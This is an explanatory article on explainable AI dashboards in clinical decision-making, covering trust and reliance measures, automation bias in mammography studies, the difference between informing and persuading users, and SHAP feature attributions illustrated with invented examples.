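# Explainable AI dashboards for clinical and other high-stakes decisions: informing users rather than persuading them

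## Decision-support dashboards and calibrated trust

A decision-support dashboard is a screen that shows an AI model's output about a case alongside the data on that case and, often, an explanation of the output. In medicine, it is the interface to a clinical decision support system, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice. Nurses and physicians use these dashboards to spot patients who are getting worse, surgeons use them to estimate the risk of an operation, and radiologists use them to read scans. Researchers have tested similar displays for university admissions and for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A professional usually makes the final decision, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make the model's output understandable enough for that person to use it well.

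A physician who accepts every answer from a good model will be right most of the time, but wrong whenever the model is wrong. If she ignores the model, she avoids its mistakes but loses its help. A useful dashboard would help her judge whether the model is likely to be right about the patient she is treating.

### From the patient record to the screen

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces clinical decision support back to rule-based programs of the late 1950s. In the modern systems it describes, a back-end model trained for one task makes a prediction from the electronic health record, which holds tables of diagnoses, treatments and test results along with free text and images. The front end displays the prediction next to the patient's data, sometimes as an alert or a recommendation (the single answer or action that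 the AI puts forward) and sometimes with an explanation. MyRiskSurgery, one of the surveyed systems, estimates the risk of complications after surgery and displays the three factors that contributed most.

A hypothetical hospital patient has low blood pressure, a normal temperature and high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, or for other reasons). The average risk of the condition that the model looks for is 20%, but the model outputs 60% for this patient. The dashboard can show only the 60%, or it can add that lactate and blood pressure raised the figure while the normal temperature lowered it. It can also compare the 60% with a cut-off that the hospital has chosen and show only "start treatment".

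That last display leaves out a lot. Even if the percentage is perfectly calibrated, four in ten patients with this output do not have the condition. The physician also knows things that were not in the model's input. For example, the patient may have had a seizure shortly before the blood sample, and a seizure can raise lactate by itself. She can use that fact only if she can find out how much the lactate contributed to the 60%.

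### Understanding, trusting and acting

If she starts treatment, an observer cannot tell from that whether she understood where the 60% came from or whether she trusts the system. Studies of AI support often fail to distinguish between action, understanding and trust, and most of the confusion comes from the word "trust".

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses two experiments from 2019 to show that studies of trust can measure different things. Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine and measured trust as a behaviour, the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues gave people different interfaces to a university admissions algorithm and measured trust as an attitude, using a survey scale. Showing people how the algorithm worked improved their comprehension but did not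 change their trust scores.

Scharowski and colleagues would use "trust" only for an attitude. They follow Lee and See (2004), who defined it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A questionnaire can measure this attitude, but reliance is behaviour that follows from the system's advice, so researchers have to observe it.

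People's stated trust in a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found mismatches between self-report and behaviour in several studies, yet also found that researchers mostly use self-reported trust. A study reporting that clinicians trusted a new dashboard more is therefore usually reporting their answers to a questionnaire. Researchers can separately count how often clinicians followed the dashboard's wrong recommendations.

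### Over-reliance and under-reliance as fractions

Over-reliance means going along with the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means deciding against it when it is right. As measures, both are shares:

Over-reliance = (wrong AI answers that the user's decision matched) ÷ (all wrong AI answers)

Under-reliance = (correct AI answers that the user decided against) ÷ (all correct AI answers)

Over-reliance should be measured as the share of wrong recommendations a user accepts, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones the user rejects, because users with the same accuracy can differ on both. Suppose two physicians each see 100 patients, with a yes-or-no recommendation that is correct for 80 of them. The first accepts every recommendation without exercising any judgement, so she gets 80 patients right, with 100% over-reliance and no under-reliance. The second uses some judgement and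 accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so his under-reliance is 10% and his over-reliance is 60%. He also gets 80 patients right, 72 by accepting the AI's recommendation and 8 by rejecting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that accuracy of the final decision was nevertheless the most common measure, used in 16 studies.

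Other popular measures have the same limitation. For numerical judgements, researchers use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. If the physician would have guessed 30% for the invented patient but settles on 45% after seeing the model's 60%, she has moved half the distance, so her weight of advice is 0.5. We can't tell from this number whether she should have moved.

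The two fractions work only when the AI's answer can be marked right or wrong, and a 60% estimate of disease is not wrong just because one patient turns out to be healthy. Experimenters therefore work mostly with categories and recommendations. The fractions also count physicians as over-reliant when they agree with a mistake they would have made alone. Raees and Papangelis describe a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to avoid this second problem. The participant decides first, then sees the AI's answer, then decides again. The researcher counts how often people who started wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments had people decide in similar steps. Twenty of the 22 also used novices or crowd workers, so this better measurement has mostly been applied to people who do not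 make such decisions in their jobs.

Low values on both fractions are roughly what trust calibration, or matching one's trust in a system to its reliability, should produce. Users need to calibrate their trust both in the system overall and in each prediction. A physician may know that a model is right for 80% of patients without knowing whether it is right for the one she is treating. Judging the model's overall reliability unaided is no easier. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. A check on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been seeing the alerts one patient at a time, which made these error rates hard to notice.

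Stated trust still matters. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sensibly argues that people's stated trust in a system should match how they behave towards it, because nobody would want a display that makes people rely more on a system they say they distrust.

### Automation bias in a mammography experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provided strong evidence of it in radiology. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next steps in care.

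The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave readers a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often readers gave the correct category. Its experience figures are average months of reading mammograms and come from *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, a report in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging.

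| Readers | Number | Experience (months) | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers got between two and three of the twelve images right on average. The most experienced group, with more than ten years of mammography, still got fewer than half right. The inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, so their attitude matched their behaviour, and both were badly calibrated for those twelve images.

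These figures come from a simulated AI. The researchers wrote its suggestions and set its error rate, and 12 wrong out of 40 is far above what Sánchez expects of systems in clinical use. No patient depended on the readings. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not read the same images without AI, so the "fall" from 79.7% to 19.8% is a difference between two sets of cases, and nobody knows how many of the twelve the readers would have missed alone. Because BI-RADS has several categories, a reader could also be wrong without choosing the AI's wrong category, so the inexperienced group's 80.2% error rate is an upper limit on its over-reliance. Harder images are very unlikely to explain the whole gap, but its true size is unknown.

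*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study that had the unaided baseline Dratsch lacked. Ten readers went through 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. On the cancers that the tool failed to mark, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without it and 39% with it. The missing marks were enough to lower sensitivity, even without a wrong category for readers to copy.

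Wrong suggestions had a smaller effect in another 2026 experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the team shifted 30% of an AI's suggestions by a single category, so that the errors looked plausible. When the six radiologists saw the suggestion before making their own decision, they still followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%).

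Readers can also follow the AI after judging the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee had picked the right BI-RADS category, the trainee still changed the patient's plan to fit the estimate. An experiment that recorded only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

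AI support can still be useful despite these results. Alongside these experiments, Sánchez cites the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Clinicians seem to struggle with confident advice they cannot easily check, whatever its source, and dashboards present a lot of such advice.

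### Why explanations looked like the remedy

The natural response to advice that people cannot check is to give them something to check. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the intuition behind explanations, which is that a person who sees a faulty one will look harder at the prediction and so be less likely to accept it if it is wrong.

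A physician who sees only an estimate of 60% can either believe it or work up the whole case herself. If the dashboard also shows that most of the rise above 20% came from the patient's lactate, she can check that one thing. She remembers that the patient had a seizure, which can raise lactate, and discounts the estimate. With another patient, whose raised lactate has no harmless explanation, the same display gives her a good reason to act on an estimate she might otherwise have dismissed. The explanation would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, provided that checking it takes her less effort than working up the whole case.

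The Milan study offers some support for this hope. When the readers also saw heat maps, which mark the image regions that most influenced the model, they followed the altered advice in 17.8% of readings, compared with 36.1% without them. But the study had only six readers, and the heat-map session came after they had read the same 200 examinations twice, so practice may account for part of the drop. Dratsch's interface also included a heat map, but his experiment did not test whether it helped.

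Developers also added explanations to encourage trust and adoption. Gambetti and colleagues describe clinicians as hesitant to rely on models whose workings they cannot see, and explainable AI as a way to gain their trust. This aim can conflict with catching errors. An explanation that made clinicians accept more of a model's answers, right or wrong, would reduce under-reliance and score well on a trust questionnaire, but it would also let more errors through. In some experiments, explanations have increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

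## How informing differs from interpreting and persuading

An explanation can lead a physician to accept more of a model's answers by helping her recognise the right ones or just by convincing her. The acceptance rate can't distinguish between the two, so it helps to start with what a dashboard could show next to a 60% risk.

### Three ways to explain a 60% estimate

Informing means giving the user findings, uncertainty and limits that she can weigh herself. For the invented patient with high lactate, low blood pressure and a normal temperature, the dashboard might read: "The estimated risk is 60%, compared with an average of 20%. High lactate and low blood pressure raised the estimate, and normal temperature lowered it. The model has no data on seizures, which can also raise lactate."

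Interpreting adds a claim about what the findings mean, as in "The high lactate suggests that this patient's tissues are short of oxygen." This saves the physician a step, but it is the step most likely to go wrong here, because the patient's seizure could explain the lactate instead.

Persuading means designing the display to get users to accept its recommendation: "The risk is three times the average, and lactate and blood pressure both point the same way. Start treatment." The facts are accurate, but the display persuades by leaving out that the patient's temperature is normal and that four in ten patients with this estimate don't have the condition.

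*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguishes informing from persuading differently. It calls an explanation strategy "descriptive" if it stays as faithful to the model as possible, and "persuasive" if it gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user. By this definition, cutting a model's forty inputs down to the three that a physician has time to read is persuasion. That seems too broad, since the short list may be what lets her catch an error. A perfectly faithful explanation can also persuade her to make a mistake if the model is wrong.

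*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility, or persuasiveness, as how convincing an interpretation makes the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the interpretation is faithful. This definition is closer to the sense needed here. The paper also argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

A team can end up designing explanations to persuade without wanting to mislead anyone. *Questioning the AI* (2020), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI products, notes that product teams tend to worry about users who trust the system too little. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) points out that if the goal is to generate trust, persuading someone that a decision is correct could become more important than giving them its true cause. A team that tries several explanations and keeps the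 one clinicians accept most often is selecting for persuasion.

### Where "inform, not persuade" comes from

The slogan comes from research on communicating evidence to the public. It is the first of five rules that Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published in Nature in 2020. The others are to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state the quality of the evidence, and to inoculate readers against misinformation. In *be clear be trustworthy*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, Spiegelhalter traces the thinking to the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea of "intelligent transparency". On this view, communicators can't expect an audience to trust them but can make themselves trustworthy.

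The rules carry over to a dashboard fairly easily. Balance without false balance would mean showing the normal temperature alongside the lactate without implying that they matter equally. Evidence quality would include how many patients the developers tested the model on and whether those patients resembled this one. Inoculation could be a note that 60% is the chance of having the condition, not the chance that treatment will help.

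Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested the five rules in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* by rewriting persuasive official texts to follow them. They belong to the same Cambridge research group, so the test was not independent. In April 2021, they gave unvaccinated UK adults one version each of a text about COVID-19 vaccines. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the persuasive text 5.28 for trustworthiness and the balanced one 5.39, a difference that was not significant. The two groups were about equally willing to get vaccinated.

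A second experiment, with 1,034 adults, used texts about building a nuclear power plant. Readers trusted the balanced version slightly more (4.92 versus 4.70), but those who read the persuasive version supported the plant more. In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who started out sceptical.

These results should reassure a designer who fears that admitting uncertainty will put clinicians off. They can't show which text led to better decisions, because there is no known correct answer to whether Britain should build a nuclear plant. For many clinical cases, however, researchers can find out later whether the AI model was right.

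### Miller's criticism of recommending and then defending

The usual explainable AI interface recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares this to asking a friend called Bluster for advice. Bluster always says what he thinks is right, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that decision support should work more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

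Miller mainly criticizes contrastive explanation, which tells the user why the system chose one option instead of another. Although it mentions both options, it gives only the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. If the system recommends treating the invented patient and the physician asks "why not wait?", the explanation repeats the lactate and the blood pressure but omits the normal temperature, which is a reason to wait. Miller therefore calls the approach persuasive. The same criticism applies to counterfactual explanation, which can show why another option is not the model's answer but gives no reasons why that option might be a good one.

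Miller sees two problems with giving people a recommendation. They fixate on it and stop looking for alternatives, and they lose control over which options they get feedback on. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph as evidence for the first problem. Trainees who fixated on an early idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An interface that shows only supporting evidence makes that search harder.

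This position paper offers little direct evidence. Rudolph did not study AI displays, and Miller's poll of a lecture audience, in which all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, measures what people imagine they would like to use. Miller also grants that recommendations can be useful. A physician who disagrees with one may reconsider and improve her decision, and one who agrees can check that her reasons match. To learn whether defending a recommendation does harm, researchers have to measure what users do when the recommendation is wrong.

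### Convincing explanations in an experiment with 1,626 people

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out a problem with earlier research. Many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will probably raise their score.

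So the researchers made the AI about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers across three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging Amazon book reviews the same way, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). In pilots, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The researchers chose study items on which the AI scored 84%, 84% and 65%. They also paid bonuses, which nobody could earn on the review tasks by copying the AI on every item.

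Each condition had about 100 people per task. Some worked without AI, some saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the model or a phrase that a researcher had picked out. For the LSAT, it was a written argument of one or two sentences. Some people saw an explanation for only the AI's answer, some saw explanations for its two most likely answers, and some saw the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

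AI help was useful on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score got 89% right, more than the AI alone (84%) or people working alone (82% in the main study). People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer got 88%. On every task, none of the explanations, including those a researcher wrote to be as good as possible, led to significantly better results than showing the confidence score without an explanation.

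The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Participants' later accounts of how they had used the AI fit this conclusion. Of the 409 accounts the team coded, only 17 mentioned using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

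Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, and participants learned after every item whether they had been right, feedback that clinicians seldom get so quickly. The researchers suggest that people noticed the obvious errors and began to discount the AI, however convincing its highlights were.

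I would be cautious about the size of these effects. Only the overall comparisons have significance tests. An AI with 84% accuracy makes eight mistakes on 50 reviews, and it made seven on the 20 LSAT questions. The finding about wrong answers therefore rests on very few items, although many people saw each one. The participants were not professionals, and the stakes were a few dollars. Bansal and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to medical diagnosis.

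They recommend that explanations be "informative, instead of just convincing". Their example of success is an explanation of the overall behaviour of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It showed that the model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk. Medical experts could see that something was wrong, however confident the model was.

### A behavioural test

The experiment suggests a way to tell informing from persuading without guessing what the designers intended. Evaluators can compare what users do with and without the display, separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. An informative display should help users accept right answers or reject wrong ones, without making them equally worse at the other. If users simply accept more of both, the display is persuading them.

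Suppose a user decides 100 cases, each with two options, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The numbers below are invented.

| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 70 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 16 | 10% | 80% | 76 |
| Informative | 68 | 4 | 15% | 20% | 84 |

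With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The number of correct decisions is therefore

correct = 80 − (right answers rejected) + (wrong answers rejected)

which gives 80 − 20 + 10 = 70 with no explanation, 80 − 8 + 4 = 76 with the persuasive display and 80 − 12 + 16 = 84 with the informative one. The user beats the AI only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. With the persuasive display she rejects twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so she would have done better to let the AI decide everything.

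Persuasion still raised her accuracy by six points. Without an explanation, she rejected 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The persuasive display led her to accept 12 of the 20 and 6 of the 10, or 60% of each. It helped only because she had been rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. If a display gets her to accept a share *p* of both groups, her score is 70 + 20*p* − 10*p*, or 70 + 10*p*. That reaches 80, the AI's own score, when *p* is 1 and she accepts everything, so persuasion of this kind cannot make her more accurate than the AI.

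Persuasion can also lower a good user's score. If the user who gets 84 right is persuaded to accept half of what she now rejects, she gains 6 right answers but loses 8, and her score falls to 82.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that as people follow an AI more often, their accuracy converges on the AI's own. Unless they follow it almost every time, how often they follow it is a poor measure of their accuracy. If an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds of cases, they could be right every time or only a third of the time, depending on which cases they follow.

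At least one recent display passes the test. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several kinds of AI assistance, on items where the AI was unsure of its own judgement. When they saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, along with search results, their accuracy rose from a baseline of 71.3% to 79.3% on items the AI had judged correctly. Their accuracy did not fall on items the AI had judged wrongly, where it was 64.0% against a baseline of 61.5%. No other kind of assistance both raised accuracy when the AI was right and avoided lowering it when the AI was wrong.

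When there are more than two options, a user can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. But 61% of people still adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it got only 28.9% of the answers right. People needed help finding the right answer as well as a reason to doubt the AI's.

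The test also scores people by how their decisions turned out. A physician can weigh the evidence properly, accept a recommendation that any colleague would have accepted, and still be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy, and the table uses only outcomes. Bad luck should mostly even out between two displays over many cases, but not in a single case, so a hospital can't use the test to determine whether one particular physician was persuaded.

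### The objection that no display is neutral

Someone has to decide which findings appear on the screen and in what order. The surgical risk system in Gambetti and colleagues' survey shows three factors, and a fourth might have changed the surgeon's mind. Even "high lactate" involves a judgement, because someone chose the level at which lactate counts as high. The 60% is also the model's interpretation of the patient's data. A critic could reasonably conclude that informing is just a subtler way of persuading.

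Research on behaviour gives the critic some support. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, writes that all environments influence behaviour to some extent, even when people are unaware of it. He classes feature attributions for a single case as close to a "disclosure nudge", which steers people by making selected information more prominent. According to *SimClinician* (2025), a testbed for simulating how psychologists work with AI, how often clinicians override advice also depends on whether it is worded categorically or probabilistically, and assertively or cautiously. Kerr and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They had not measured support for the power plant beforehand, so they could not say whether the persuasive text had raised it or the balanced one had lowered it.

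I think the critic is right that no display is neutral, but the behavioural test requires only cases with known answers. The informative display in the table influences the user a great deal, changing her mind on at least 14 cases. It is informative because those changes lead her to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Some decisions can't be checked against a correct answer. Whether a frail patient should have an operation depends partly on what she values, and no later test result will settle it. In such cases, designers can only set rules for the display itself. They can rank findings by how much each one changed the estimate, up or down, and let users open those that don't fit on the screen. Such rules limit designers' ability to favor one side, but they don't guarantee better decisions.

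Franklin proposes a more demanding standard for cases that do have answers. He contrasts nudges with "boosts", which improve people's own skill, and suggests testing doctors without the AI about two weeks after they used it. If they maintain their performance, they have learned something. He guesses that counterfactual explanations and explanations of a model's overall behaviour are closer to boosts than single-case attributions are, but he did not test this experimentally.

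### The objection that busy users need interpretation

An emergency physician with a full waiting room may want to know what the findings mean rather than weigh a list of them herself. Franklin cites a 2022 experiment in which people found more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy. Participants rated a plain-English list of the variables in a model as more understandable than numerical attributions, though people with a background in AI get more out of numbers. Kerr and colleagues' balanced vaccine text was 542 words long, compared with 289 for the persuasive one, and readers said it took slightly more effort.

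Miller concedes much of this. He expects evaluative AI to demand more mental effort than recommendations, and intends it for medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent and leave time to explore options. He accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale. Bansal and colleagues likewise describe a tension among speed, accuracy and independent judgement.

A dashboard can meet a user's need for interpretation without trying to persuade her. "The high lactate suggests a shortage of oxygen, though a recent seizure could also explain it" is an interpretation that takes a few seconds to read and leaves the physician able to disagree. It becomes a problem if she can't see the findings behind it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, describes earlier interfaces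 that show a plain-language summary first, with the raw data behind it. It also notes that clinicians don't necessarily need the mathematics, and that they can treat the AI as one signal to check against the patient's history.

A harder version of the objection is that a persuasive display that raises correct decisions from 70 to 76 in every hundred may help six more patients, so refusing to use it looks overly scrupulous. An informative display that raises correct decisions to 84 is the better choice where one is available, but Fok argues that one often won't be. He thinks explanations are useful only insofar as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

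In those tasks, someone who cares only about accuracy should let the AI decide alone, which gets 80 right, instead of persuading users to agree with it. The usual reason not to is that law or ethics requires a responsible human. Persuading that person to agree with the AI defeats the purpose of having them there. Bansal and colleagues call soothing doctors into compliance this way "ethically fraught." The persuasive display in the table also makes the AI's 20 mistakes harder to notice, so the user catches 4 of them instead of 10.

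The distinction between informing and persuading therefore holds, but it depends on how an interpretation affects the user's decisions. The same words may inform one reader and persuade another. A physician who knows about the seizure can use "high lactate suggests a shortage of oxygen" to find the weak point in the estimate, while a colleague who has just come on shift may simply believe it. Training probably matters too. DHInsights reports a study of skin diagnosis in which written AI explanations often made people more confident in wrong answers, but trained clinicians were much harder to sway. A display that informs specialists may therefore persuade their students, so developers need to test it on both.

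## Feature scores, heat maps, similar cases and counterfactuals

Most prediction models don't output reasons. To show a line such as "high lactate raised the estimate", software usually has to work out afterwards how much the lactate mattered to the model, often by changing the model's input and recording how its output changes. Several methods do this, and each gives the physician something different to check.

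### What a feature score measures

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. A widely used method for tables of patient data is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a patient *x* with *n* inputs, the scores satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the patient, φ₀ is its average output over a reference group, and each other φ is the score of one input. For the invented patient with the 60% estimate, the sum is

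0.20 + 0.28 (lactate) + 0.20 (blood pressure) − 0.08 (temperature) = 0.60

The physician sees this as a bar chart, with long bars for lactate and blood pressure pointing one way and a short bar for temperature pointing the other.

To get the scores, SHAP starts from the average and reveals the patient's inputs to the model one at a time. The model can't run with blanks, so the software fills in whatever is still hidden with values from other patients and averages the results. Suppose that produces these figures:

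| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Lactate | 42% |
| Blood pressure | 34% |
| Temperature | 12% |
| Lactate and blood pressure | 68% |
| Lactate and temperature | 34% |
| Blood pressure and temperature | 26% |
| All three | 60% |

Lactate adds 22 points if it comes first (20% to 42%) but 34 points if it comes after blood pressure (34% to 68%). Three inputs can come in six orders. Lactate adds 22 points in three of them and 34 in the other three, and the average is 28. In general, the score of input *i* is

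φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the average output with only that set revealed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

With forty inputs there are more than a trillion such sets, so real software samples some of them and estimates the scores by regression. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortcut and a method that scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones, to recover what the averaging hides. For the invented patient, the method would give 22 points to lactate, 14 to blood pressure, −8 to temperature and 12 to the combination of high lactate with low blood pressure. This describes the model better, but it gives the physician one more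 line to read, and with forty inputs there would be 780 pairs.

These scores describe how the model uses its inputs, not what causes the patient's risk. A patient whose tissues are short of oxygen and a patient who has just had a seizure get the same 28 points for lactate if their inputs are the same. If a drug cleared lactate from the blood without treating the underlying problem, the estimate would fall but the patient would be no better off. SHAP rankings of risk factors have the same limit. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* treats its rankings as specific to the model and as a source of hypotheses, rather than as evidence of a stable biological hierarchy.

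The scores also don't prove that the 60% is right. SHAP always produces scores that add up to the model's output, so if the model had wrongly put this patient at 90%, the scores would have added up to 90% and the chart would have looked just as tidy. A physician can catch an error only when one of the bars contradicts something she knows.

### Easier scores and higher acceptance

Many clinicians find the raw charts hard to follow. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) showed a SHAP-based dashboard to four healthcare workers in Slovenia. The workers found it too complex and detailed, and wanted simple charts of the few most important factors.

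*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether a more familiar format changes decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a decision support system's advice. The advice was shown as a result alone, with SHAP scores, or with a clinical explanation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers balanced the order. Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than in either of the other formats. Acceptance was also higher when trust, satisfaction and usability ratings were higher.

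None of these measures separates good advice from bad, so none shows whether the clinicians made better decisions. The clinical wording gives some reason to doubt that they did. "Lactate: +28 points" doesn't say why the lactate is high, but an explanation that attributes it to poor oxygen supply would be wrong for the patient who had a seizure.

In the 2023 study *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

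### The insulin-dosing test

He and colleagues measured accuracy as well as opinion. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai can expand each recommendation to see the ten inputs, or pairs of inputs, that contributed most to it.

Before the test, the team changed how the explanations worked because standard methods had given results that looked medically odd. For the same model, SHAP scores showed no significant association between a patient's age and the insulin dose, and scores from another method, integrated gradients, showed none for kidney function. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team turned their objections into mathematical constraints on the scores. For one patient, staff had cut the insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7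 to 14.8 mmol/L. This combination counted toward a lower dose in the original explanation but toward a higher dose in the constrained version. Specialists judged 52.5% of the items in the original explanations to be right in feature, direction and size, compared with 74.3% in the final ones.

This makes the explanations more sensible but possibly less faithful to the model, because the constraints changed the scores and not the dosing model itself. If the model really did recommend less insulin because that patient's blood sugar was rising, the new explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. A similar constraint would have hidden the asthma error in Bansal and colleagues' pneumonia example. The odd insulin score may instead have been an estimation artefact that the constraint corrected, and agreement with specialists can't show which of these happened.

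Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Three specialists supplied the reference doses.

| Measure | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

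Accuracy was significantly higher in the statistical sense with the full system than with no AI, but not with the AI's dose alone. He and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations are sometimes indispensable. However, the gain in accuracy from the AI's dose alone to the full system (the last two columns) was not significant, so the claim lacks direct support. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The result for confidence is clearer. It rose significantly with the AI's dose and again with the full system. Senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy hardly changed.

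In ten further cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled its explanation, attaching contributions to the wrong inputs. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled items made medical sense, and nobody warned the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior doctors most affected.

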